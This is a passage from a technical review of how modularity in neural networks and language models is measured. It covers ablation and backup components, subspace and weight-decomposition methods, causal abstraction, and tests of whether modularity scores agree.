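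Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups are dormant. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the main signal for judging statements true or false. They changed this signal gradually and measured the contributions of neurons and other components in later layers. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components changed linearly, and 52 of these rose as the main signal fell. For example, if λ is the strength of the main signal, a component that contributes 1 − 3λ subtracts 2 from the correct answer in the intact model (λ = 1) and adds 1 when the main signal is gone (λ = 0).

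Such a component always works against the main signal, and an ablation only removes what it was opposing. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit for names. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that the backup response in another model grew as the researchers removed retrieval heads one by one. A straight line suggests that at least some backups are active in the intact model, though it doesn't rule out switches elsewhere.

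If a module has either kind of backup, removing the module does little harm to its own function, so it may fail a selectivity test even though that function is clear and single. Backups can also hide overlap between modules. Han and colleagues scored neurons one at a time and kept only those that support the correct answer. This method would miss dormant backups, which have no effect in the intact model, and components that normally oppose the correct answer. Two domains could therefore depend on the same backups even though their lists of top neurons look separate.

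Testing every combination isn't practical, since even the smallest model in that study has 1.3 million neurons of the relevant kind, which form about 860 billion pairs. Yet *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* notes that some systems show a deficit only after particular combinations of lesions. Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. In the rock example, this would mean letting Billy throw alone.

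How often this problem occurs is uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because several causes usually add up and each has some measurable effect. Shilov and colleagues' redundant neurons for the word "an" are close to an example.

### Inputs outside the test

An ablation test covers only the inputs the researchers choose. If a part matters for only one input in a thousand, removing it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, however specialised it is. A narrow test can also make different parts look alike. In an example from Mueller, one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, but both help predict the names of countries. The two may be interchangeable on questions about countries, and telling them apart would require more varied questions.

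The effect of an ablation may not carry over to other inputs either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares lesions found with two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. The two sets of lesions had heads in common, but a lesion that produced a particular impairment on one task rarely produced it on the other.

Accuracy also reveals little about how a model fails. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to a transformer's feed-forward layers, the MLPs between its attention layers, led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention caused a different pattern of errors. Han and colleagues found something similar when they asked a model about a rubber band left in a hot car. With its language neurons removed, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right, and with its physical reasoning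 neurons removed, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

Finally, a part can look selective because nobody tested its other functions. Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and the code neurons seemed to matter only for code. But when the researchers added a test of mathematical word problems in English, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons.

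## What modules are made of: neurons, subspaces or weights

Before computing a modularity score, a researcher has to decide which elements to group. Most of the researchers mentioned so far grouped neurons, because neurons are easy to list and switch off. But a network can keep two computations completely separate even when every neuron takes part in both. Some researchers therefore group directions in the space of activations, or pieces of the weights. This gives them more freedom to find modules, including modules that the network doesn't really have.

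### Two variables in two neurons

Suppose a network has two independent inputs, u and v, and has to copy them to its outputs y₁ and y₂. Its hidden layer has two neurons without an activation function:

h₁ = (u + v)/√2 and h₂ = (u − v)/√2

The output layer recovers u as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If u and v are each +1 or −1, setting h₁ to zero leaves both outputs correct when u and v differ, but makes both zero when u and v are equal. Setting h₂ to zero does the reverse. Removing either neuron therefore harms both outputs, so neither looks specialised.

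The activity along the direction (1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two neurons, is exactly u. Removing this activity leaves v/√2 in h₁ and −v/√2 in h₂, so y₁ becomes 0 and y₂ is still v. Removing the activity along (1, −1)/√2 removes v and leaves u intact. The two directions therefore show a perfect double dissociation that the individual neurons do not show.

Other measures also depend on this choice. All eight weights in the network have a size of about 0.71, and no grouping of its neurons has a Q above 0. If the directions u and v replace the two hidden neurons, the network splits into two separate tracks, with a Q of 0.5 and an n-cut of 0. The two neurons have 1 bit of mutual information, while u and v have none.

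The hidden layer here has no activation function, so using directions instead of neurons as its elements doesn't change what the network computes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations just before a ReLU would change what the network computes. Neurons are therefore not an arbitrary choice of element in a ReLU layer, but each neuron may still have more than one function.

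### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated things. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) considers two explanations for such neurons. A layer may have no more features than neurons but store the features along directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the example with u and v. Or it may store more features than it has neurons, which is usually called superposition and can work if only a few features are active at a time.

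A rotation can separate the features in the first case but not in the second. As an example of the second, a layer of two neurons could store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. Removing one feature's direction would also remove a quarter of the variance of each of the other two. No rotation can prevent this, because two dimensions can't contain three mutually orthogonal directions.

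Polysemantic neurons led the AI Safety Camp team to wonder, at the end of its 2022 proposal, whether defining modules as groups of neurons still gave too much weight to a network's physical structure. The team considered using subspaces instead, but said this thinking was in its infancy. Its measure of information exchange would carry over easily, since researchers can shuffle the activity within a subspace just as they can shuffle the activations of a group of neurons.

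Saha and colleagues stress that finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough to tell whether a network is modular. A rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and still keep them in separate subspaces. But a network can also spread its activity across many neurons without any subspaces that serve one computation and not another. Only an intervention on the subspaces can distinguish these cases.

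### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity, each more permissive than the one before. Unit-level modularity requires two functions to use different neurons. Orthogonal modularity requires only that some rotation of the activations puts the functions in separate subspaces. Linear modularity also allows stretching and shearing, so the two subspaces don't have to be at right angles.

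Shearing matters when a layer stores two variables along directions that aren't perpendicular, such as u along (1, 0) and v along (1, 1)/√2. Removing the direction (1, 0) removes u, but also half the variance of v, because the two directions are 45 degrees apart. A researcher can instead use an invertible linear map to recover u and v from the activations, set u to zero and reverse the map, which leaves v unchanged.

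At every level, the method multiplies the activations h by a matrix Q (not the Q score) and splits the result into three parts:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The part z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and z_rest contains everything else. At the unit level, Q only reorders the neurons. For networks with explicit tasks, training adjusts Q together with two simple linear readouts, one of which predicts the correct answers to task A from z_A and the other those to task B from z_B. Saha and colleagues then run the network on new trials, set z_A or z_B to zero at every time step, and reverse the map. Their double dissociation index is

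DDI = max(0, min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(δ_A, δ_B))

Here Δ_A is the accuracy task A loses when z_A is set to zero, and δ_A is what it loses when z_B is set to zero. The index is positive only if the smaller of the two intended losses exceeds the larger of the two unintended ones.

One of their recurrent networks receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that sets which of the two it should report. The intact network is 87.2% accurate on both. Removing the motion subspace lowers accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour subspace lowers it to 84.6% for motion and 55.8% for colour. The index is the smaller intended loss, 0.314, minus the larger unintended loss, 0.036, which gives 0.28.

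This score is better than it looks because guessing gives 50% accuracy in this task, so the index can't exceed about 0.37 unless the damage makes the network worse than guessing. Scores from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable. The separation is incomplete, since removing z_rest lowers accuracy on both tasks to about 72%.

Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks at once and compared two tasks that share no computation. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh and others softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The table gives the index for these two tasks, and for motion and colour.

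| Elements | Softplus, 11 tasks | Tanh, 11 tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| Directions from a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The neurons in the 11-task networks were sorted by how much more their activity varied in one task than in the other. In the tanh networks, a more thorough search for the best assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08.

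The activation function's apparent effect on modularity depends on how modularity is measured. Softplus networks score 0.59 points higher than tanh networks when neurons are compared, 0.36 higher with rotated directions and 0.23 higher with a linear map. Much of the apparent effect may therefore be on whether modules line up with neurons rather than on whether the network has modules. A selection hypothesis should state in advance which of these it is about.

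#### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces in image classifiers for content (what an image depicts) and style (its textures and colours). They rendered each of 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. They trained one subspace to give similar activity for images with the same content, and the other for images with the same style. They did the same for meaning and grammar in language models, using paraphrases for meaning and sentences with the same structure but different words for grammar.

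They tested these subspaces by finding, for each of 10,000 new images, the 99 images with the most similar activity in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the nearest images in the style subspace shared the original's style 16 times as often as those in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 when the method could only sort neurons. For content, the corresponding ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other architectures showed the same pattern, but ResNets had ratios close to 1 at all three levels.

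In the language model Pythia 410M, the meaning subspace was 94% less accurate than the grammar subspace at finding a sentence with the same structure. The grammar subspace was 66% less accurate than the meaning subspace at finding a paraphrase. When the modules were made of neurons instead of subspaces, these differences were only 33% and 16%.

Retrieval shows that a model represents two properties along different directions, but not that it uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that the vision and language results need behavioural tests, such as removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still judge texture. Without such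 tests, the vision and language results are much weaker evidence of functional modularity than the results from recurrent networks.

### Maps that find modules anywhere

If researchers may transform the activations before looking for modules, a flexible enough transformation might let them find modules in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a result of this kind for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose an invertible map from activations to new variables and assign some of these variables to each step of the algorithm. They then replace one step's variables with their values from another input, reverse the map and run the rest of the network. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if its output always matches what the algorithm would give after the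 same replacement.

Without limits on the map, this test is empty. Sutter and colleagues prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some set of activations in each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
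- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each set of activations identifying its input uniquely. A map with no limits can therefore work like a lookup table that finds the input, calculates what the algorithm would do, and chooses activations that produce that answer. The match then depends mostly on the map and hardly on the network's own structure. As a result, a network that solves two tasks could be matched to an algorithm with a separate track for each, however entangled its computation is.

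The problem also appears in experiments. Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues matched small untrained networks, with over 80% accuracy, to an algorithm that compares pairs of inputs. They also matched untrained language models perfectly to an algorithm that chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task. They note that their proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. For an algorithm that copies the first input, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map they tried.

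#### Limits and controls

Saha and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by using only linear maps and limiting their condition number, the ratio of a map's largest stretch to its smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1. Some of their maps for images reached about 10,000, which is a weak limit because such a map can separate two directions that differ by only about a hundredth of a degree.

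Their controls are more convincing. In ten motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. For tasks that share computation, the best index at any setting was 0.05. In the image classifiers, maps trained on shuffled content and style labels found no separation. The method therefore doesn't produce modules from arbitrary labels. However, none of these controls used an untrained network, which is an obvious test to add given the results of Sutter and colleagues.

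#### Parasite features

These controls don't rule out another problem with linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose this idle neuron is −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", and that activity along another direction is −1 for singular verbs and +1 for plural ones. A researcher runs the model on "the man" and swaps in the activity from "the woman" along a direction halfway between these two. This raises both values by 3. The verb value goes from −1 to 2, so the model now prefers "are" to "is". Gender appears to control the number of the verb, but only because the researcher's map mixes the two directions. A rotation can transfer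 at most half the difference in the idle neuron's values to the verb direction, whereas other linear maps can amplify the difference.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent whether an addition carries a one. Changing its value changed the tens digit as expected, but removing the subspace lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't normally depend on the subspace, although other parts of the model might have compensated for its removal.

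Ablation is therefore a valuable check, but a linear map can distort ablations too. Suppose the output depends on neuron t but not on neuron s. The map z₁ = s, z₂ = t − 10s is invertible and has a condition number of about 100. Setting z₁ to zero and reversing the map appears to remove only s, but it also changes t to t − 10s, which could ruin the output. Rotations can't amplify an unused signal in this way.

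Saha and colleagues' training doesn't directly reward such a distortion, because it only requires each subspace to contain the information for its task. But they also saved versions of each map during training and kept the one whose ablations looked most selective, which might favor distorted maps. The 0.37 from rotation in tanh networks is therefore more reliable than the 0.47 from a linear map. The motion and colour result depends entirely on linear maps. A simple check would be to delete the directions that the map reads from, without reversing the map. If the network can still do the task, the original ablation was adding interference rather than removing something the network needs.

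### Directions that interact little

Saha and colleagues choose two functions first and then look for a subspace for each. The local interaction basis does not require any functions to be named in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues, then at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to find directions that interact as little as possible with directions in the next layer. The method has four steps:

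1. In each layer, find the directions along which activations vary independently, drop those that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Working backwards from the output, calculate how a small change along each direction would affect the next layer. Rotate the directions to line up with the strongest effects, and drop those that have almost none.
3. Measure how strongly each direction affects each direction in the next layer, averaged over the data. These values are the edges of a graph.
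4. Search the graph for the partition with the highest Q, using the logarithm of each edge's strength.

In the example with u and v, this method finds the right directions if the output layer uses u twice as strongly as v. If the layer uses both equally, as in the original example, every rotation meets the criterion equally well, so the method can't identify the right directions.

The team tested the method on five small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks usually solve the task with waves of several frequencies, so each frequency should form its own module. In the clearest network, the modules mostly separated the frequencies, but only after the team adjusted the resolution of the search. The other networks gave less clear results, and the team concluded that the search for modules was unreliable.

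In small image classifiers, the method found a chain of directions that distinguished animals from vehicles. When the researchers set one of these directions to its average value for the correct group, accuracy on ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which shows that the network used that direction. But the researchers found no evidence of modularity in the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, where the directions were hard to interpret and the connections between them remained fairly dense.

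Language models may still have modules despite this result. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this is wrong for language models. If a model uses superposition, each direction mixes many features, and these mixtures can interact densely even if the features don't.

### Components of the weights

Another approach is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training encodes them there. A layer's weights can also be divided into more components than the layer has neurons, which makes superposition less of an obstacle.

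The first method of this kind, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), splits a network's weights into components that each cover the whole network and add up to the original weights. For each input, it keeps only the few components that seem to matter most and trains them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute this takes by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces and training a second network to predict which pieces are necessary for each input.

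Each piece has rank one, meaning that it reads the activity along one direction and writes the result along another. In the example with u and v, the weights between the hidden layer and the outputs split into two such pieces:

- One reads (1, 1)/√2, which is u, and writes to y₁.
- The other reads (1, −1)/√2, which is v, and writes to y₂.

The method can discover the split if v is 0 for some inputs, because the second piece then does nothing and a researcher can remove it. But if u and v are always both active, every input needs two pieces however the weights are divided, so the method has little basis for choosing this split. It can therefore miss modules that are always used together, even if they exchange no information.

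Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled this approach up to a small language model. They trained the pieces to add up to the original weights and to each be simple. They also trained for as few pieces as possible to matter on any input, and for the output to stay the same when the unimportant ones are removed in any combination.

The last condition excludes a decomposition that would otherwise look perfect but reveal nothing about how the network works. It could have a separate component for every training example, which produces the right output for that example and matters for no other, plus one component that makes the total match the original weights. Each output would need only one component, but the components would interfere with each other if several were present at once. During training, the method therefore searches for the most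 harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components to remove, and adjusts the components to limit the damage. Rescaling ReLU neurons doesn't change a component's importance, because importance depends on the effects of removal.

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered at each position in a text. Many pieces had recognisable roles. For example, two pieces helped the model predict a closing angle bracket after one prompt. Removing one lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Pieces of the attention layers often spanned several heads, so heads aren't natural modules either, at least in this model.

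The decomposition is only approximate. The model's error at predicting text rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when the researchers partly removed unimportant pieces at random. A longer search for harmful combinations could still find ones that changed the model's output drastically, so the pieces that seem unimportant for an input do have some influence on the output.

#### Has anyone measured modularity in these components?

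Bushnaq and colleagues do not report a modularity score for their decomposition. They assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they describe a network without this property as not modular. The 2.1% figure supports that assumption, but it measures how few pieces the model uses at once, not how the pieces are connected. If a model used only a few pieces for each input, but every pair of pieces worked together on some input, the pieces might not divide into modules at all.

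To look for modules, a researcher has to group the pieces. The 2026 method can merge pieces that tend to matter at the same positions, as long as merging shortens the description of which pieces are in use. The researchers rarely used these groups because single pieces were already easy to interpret. They also did not tune the main setting carefully, so better groupings may exist. The grouping misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text, as happens when attention moves information from one word to another.

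Pieces that matter at the same positions may not exchange signals, so grouping them this way would have the same weakness as grouping correlated neurons. A more direct test would change the output of one group of pieces and measure how the others respond. If researchers used the same formula for information exchange with neurons and subspaces, they could compare all three kinds of element in a single network.

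## Whether the measures agree

Researchers have rarely applied different kinds of measure to the same network, and when they have, the results have often differed. Lange and colleagues got different clusters depending on whether they compared neurons by what drives them or by what they affect. For some of the expert families that Salomone and colleagues tested, the conclusion changed with the text and the measure of harm. Disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Researchers can test that only on networks whose modules they already know, or on networks they have designed to mislead a particular score.

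### Weights against derivatives

In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team compared a modularity score based on weights with one based on derivatives, which show how much a small change in one neuron affects another. The team reported that the two gave very different results, and that one might detect statistically significant modularity in a network where the other detected none. The team mentioned this in a list of ideas for experiments, without giving figures or saying which score had detected the modularity.

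We should expect some disagreement between measures based on weights and those based on derivatives. If a bias keeps a ReLU neuron at zero, small changes in its inputs don't change its activation, so the derivatives are 0 however large the weights are. Derivatives therefore depend on the data, unlike weights. But they share one flaw with weights, since rescaling a ReLU neuron changes both.

The team also reported that, according to Daniel Filan, his group reran the clusterability experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce. This account is second-hand, and the team didn't name the other measure. Filan's dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), includes the original experiments and concludes that clusterability is common. Its final chapter doesn't mention the null result.

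The published result closest to the unpublished null result is the lack of significant clusterability when networks were divided into two groups. In that test, the MNIST networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 0.333, and their shuffled copies averaged 0.330. The unpublished result is a reason for more caution about the positive findings, but it is too vague to overturn them.

### Does modular structure produce specialised modules?

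Béna and Goodman made the most careful comparison of structure and function, with their two recurrent modules for handwritten digits. The network has to output one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether both are odd or both are even. In the 2025 version, each module has 25 neurons with dense connections among them. The researchers varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. The Q of this partition is

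Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 if every possible connection exists and 0.5 if the modules are isolated. When Q is 0.4, there can still be 69 connections between the modules in each direction, and when Q is 0.49, there can be six.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** They froze the network and trained a second one to identify a digit from the activity of a single module.
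- **Ablation:** They trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded how much accuracy each digit lost.
- **Correlation:** They checked how much more similar a module's activity is for two inputs that share a digit than for two random inputs.

Each method gives a number M(m,k) for the link between module m and digit k. After rescaling, 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The specialisation of the whole network is

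F = |[M(0,0) − M(0,1)] − [M(1,0) − M(1,1)]| / 2

Suppose a probe identifies each module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 46%. Guessing gives 10%, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.4. Subtracting the second digit's value from the first's gives 0.5 for one module and −0.5 for the other, so F is |0.5 − (−0.5)|/2 = 0.5. If both modules specialise equally in the same digit, F is 0.

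All three measures rose steeply near the maximum Q. In the 2021 version, Béna and Goodman used modules of 100 neurons and a partly different set of measures. Two of these began to rise only above a Q of 0.49. The third, which involved training a mask for each digit and checking which module the remaining weights were in, increased substantially from a Q of about 0.4. All three therefore rose with Q, but at a Q of 0.45 only the third would indicate that the modules had begun to specialise.

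The agreement between the three measures, which Béna and Goodman find reassuring, is only weak support for the measures because the main comparison varied a single factor. Any measure that falls as the modules mix more of their signals would show the same trend.

One reason for the mismatch with Q is that Q depends on what fraction of the possible connections between modules are present, while the amount of information the modules can exchange depends on the number of connections. Ten connections in each direction give a Q of 0.484 with 25 neurons per module and 0.499 with 100. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections when each module had its own input. Their Q also ignores the trained weights, so a connection with a weight near zero counts as much as a strong one. A Q based on the trained weights might match function better. Béna and Goodman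 acknowledge that Q may not be the best structural measure and didn't systematically compare alternatives.

The functional measures can also miss specialisation. When the modules had separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions, which required it to know both digits. Such a network gets a low specialisation score, although deciding and supplying context are arguably different functions. Béna and Goodman also point out that they tested only the two modules they had built, so a network with a low score could still contain specialised groups of neurons that cut across both.

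Specialisation also depended on the data, and fell when the two digits were often the same. Béna and Goodman explain that one digit then reveals a lot about the other, so the modules have less reason to specialise. If the test data had the same correlation, part of the fall could come from the measure, since a probe that recognises one digit could often predict the other.

The score even changed while a single network was running. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both modules started to specialise in that digit. A specialisation score for a recurrent network therefore needs to be reported with the time step at which it was measured.

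### Training a network to have separate groups

If structure and function are linked, weakening the connections between groups of neurons should make the groups more specialised. Golechha and colleagues tested this by rewarding networks during training for a high share of squared weight inside groups. They calculated this share separately for each weight matrix and assigned neurons arbitrarily to groups of equal size instead of searching for a good partition. The table gives the share for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two passes of further training.

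| Groups | Expected by chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The trained networks achieved a nearly perfect score on this measure. Golechha and colleagues switched off one group at a time, or all groups but one, to see what each group did. In an image classifier, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups in networks trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes. In a Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward, and the model trained with it performed worse.

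The main text concludes from the GPT-2 results that only one or two of the four groups can handle most examples alone. An appendix describes the same figures as counts of groups that fail, which would mean that three groups can each handle many of the examples. These readings contradict each other, so the figures don't support a conclusion about specialisation either way.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits, where a circuit is what remains of a network after removing every connection that a given class doesn't need. In the image classifiers, circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than circuits in networks trained with the penalty. The penalised connections are only a tiny share of the network, so Golechha and colleagues infer that training reorganised the circuits. A simpler explanation may be that once a neuron feeding the penalised layer has no path to a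 class, its 4,096 incoming weights are also unnecessary for that class. The penalty could therefore shrink circuits considerably without changing how the network divides up its task.

An earlier workshop version, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2024), was more optimistic. It reported that the groups learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" and called the approach promising. The 2025 paper concludes that the groups didn't bring the expected benefits for interpretability. The comparison with ordinary networks is important because specialised groups aren't evidence that the reward worked if the same specialisation appears without it.

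This is strong evidence that raising a structural score close to its maximum need not make the groups more specialised. It is weaker evidence about networks that really consist of separate tracks, because signals from different groups can mix again between layers unless the groups in one matrix line up with those in the next. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their score may work at the wrong level of detail.

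### Networks with known modules

The most direct way to validate a measure is to apply it to networks whose modules researchers already know. Mayner's experiment on 20 small networks comes closest to this, because the networks' parameters show which components of the weights belong together. Mayner gave each of the ten grouping methods the correct number of groups, which a researcher wouldn't normally know.

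K-FAC, the measure based on the curvature of the error, had a low average score but scored 0.80 in one of the four families of networks. Given one pair from the same mechanism and one from different mechanisms, it also rated the first pair as more similar 94% of the time. The clustering step lost most of this information when it turned similarities into groups. Poor clustering can therefore produce a poor partition even if the measure is good, so a validation should test the measure and the clustering separately.

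The choice of test networks can also change which measure scores best, as the reversed ranking on Mayner's 27 artificial cases showed. Coactivation scored 0.48 higher than output gradients in another constructed test, where the mechanisms were active on unrelated inputs but had the same effect on the output. The difference shrank to 0.22 when the mechanisms were more often active together. This is as expected, since coactivation separates mechanisms by when they matter, whereas output gradients separate them by what they do. A fair set of test networks would need modules that differ in both ways.

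Mayner also compared groupings in a language model with 67 million parameters, where nobody knows the correct modules. Mayner removed the groups selected for a behaviour and measured how much the model's prediction worsened. For the sentence "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the coactivation groups lowered the log probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, compared with less than 2 for groups from K-FAC or from a related gradient measure. However, removing the coactivation groups also disrupted unrelated text more, so the results show that these groups mattered more for the behaviour, but not that they were more selective.

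None of this tests Q or n-cut on neurons, or information exchange. Q has been tested on artificial graphs. *Significant community structure via statistical tests?* describes a random network with one planted group of six nodes, all connected to each other. This network's highest Q was significantly above that of fully random networks (P = 0.002), yet most of the groups in the partition with that Q were meaningless. A different method, which fits a statistical model of groups to the network, recovered exactly the six planted nodes. Scoring significantly above a null model therefore doesn't validate a partition. Likewise, when a neural network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, a small part of the network could be responsible for the difference.

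Compilers that turn a program into transformer weights could provide better test cases, because the programmer knows which steps the network carries out. Filan suggests using them to study networks as programs, but no one seems to have published a test of modularity measures on compiled networks. Compiled weights may be much tidier than trained ones, so success on them would be only a minimum requirement for a measure.

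A network trained on a task with separate parts may not develop separate modules, so such a task can't replace known modules as a test of a measure. Filan repeated the comparison of "same" and "diff" image pairs with convolutional networks, putting the two images in separate input channels. The "diff" networks were only somewhat more clusterable than the "same" networks. Nobody knows whether the measure missed modules or the networks solved the task without forming them.

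A simple alternative would be to train two networks separately and treat them as one. The correct partition is then certain, and the weights come from ordinary training. Researchers could give the two halves correlated inputs, which should raise the correlation between the halves but leave the information exchanged between them at 0. They could then add connections between the halves, train the combined network further on a task that requires communication, and check whether each score changes.

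### Networks built to fool a measure

In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team proposed trying to build networks that score well on a modularity measure without being modular, then asking whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. It also suggested training one small network and comparing the partitions obtained with all the existing measures. No published study seems to do either systematically, but several experiments have tested individual measures.

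There is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to rescale neurons in ways that make Q or n-cut misleading, but training that rewards a low n-cut encourages such rescaling, so Filan normalised the weights. Even so, before pruning, only one of ten networks trained for a low n-cut scored better than all 50 of its shuffled copies, compared with two of ten ordinary networks. After pruning, seven of the networks trained for a low n-cut did so, compared with four of the ordinary ones.

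Other measures have failed when researchers trained networks to satisfy them. Tomoda and colleagues penalised mutual information between two groups, and in one case one group performed the whole task while the other produced mostly noise. The score for Golechha and colleagues' networks also failed if we treat it as a sign of functional modules.

Some researchers have deliberately looked for cases where a measure misleads. Network scientists have constructed graphs in which a partition almost unrelated to the natural one has a higher Q than the natural one, and that Q can be arbitrarily close to 1. Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps can find an algorithm in an untrained network. Psychologists have a memory model that produces a double dissociation without separate verbal and spatial modules.

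Nobody appears to have tried to fool a measure of information exchange in a trained network. An obvious way to try is to use a network whose modules affect each other only in states that no real input produces. A measure that forces values in the network can create those states, and so detect an exchange that never happens on real inputs.

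## Testing what causes modularity

When networks with a proposed cause of modularity get a higher modularity score, this supports a selection hypothesis only if the treatment couldn't have changed the score in some other way. For example, a penalty on connections acts directly on the weights that determine Q and n-cut. The best-known hypotheses concern changing goals, penalties on connections, noise and the energy used by neural activity. Their tests differ a lot in how well they separate the proposed cause from the modularity measure.

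### Goals that change while their subtasks stay the same

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) call modularly varying goals the leading explanation for modularity in biology. On this view, organisms keep facing the same subproblems in new combinations, so a design that handles each subproblem separately can adapt by changing only one part. Kashtan and Alon (2005) tested this idea in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* by evolving logic circuits and small neural networks.

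The neural networks received eight on/off pixels from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns in the right half as a right object. When the goal was fixed, the networks had to report whether both objects were present ("L and R"), and they evolved dense connections. When the goal switched every few generations between "L and R" and "L or R", the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. They also had a higher Qm, the normalized version of Q, than the networks evolved under the fixed goal.

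A modular network can make this switch by changing a single bias. Suppose one module outputs l and the other r, each +1 if it detects its object and −1 if it doesn't, and the final neuron outputs yes when l + r + b is above 0. With b = −1 the network computes "L and R", and with b = +1 it computes "L or R". Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes of goal lead a population to a region where good solutions to both goals lie close together, and that this region seems to contain the modular networks.

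*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A small example shows how it can arise. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by a two-by-two table of weights. If the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), any table works as long as each row adds up to 1. If a second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), the only table that meets both goals has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it keeps the two inputs separate.

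Qm is a reasonable measure for this hypothesis. Switching goals doesn't remove any connections by itself, and Qm compares each network with random networks with the same degrees, so a drop in the number of connections alone wouldn't explain a higher score. The main doubt is whether the effect is reliable.

#### A replication that failed

In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce the neural network result and got densely connected networks under both fixed and varying goals. The team left out the logic circuits because neural networks were easier to implement, and it used a simpler rule than the original experiment to choose each generation's parents. Trying other selection rules, mutation rates and population sizes didn't change the outcome. An exact copy of the experiment might still produce modular networks. But if varying goals are a general cause of modularity in nature, the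 effect shouldn't disappear when the rule for choosing parents changes.

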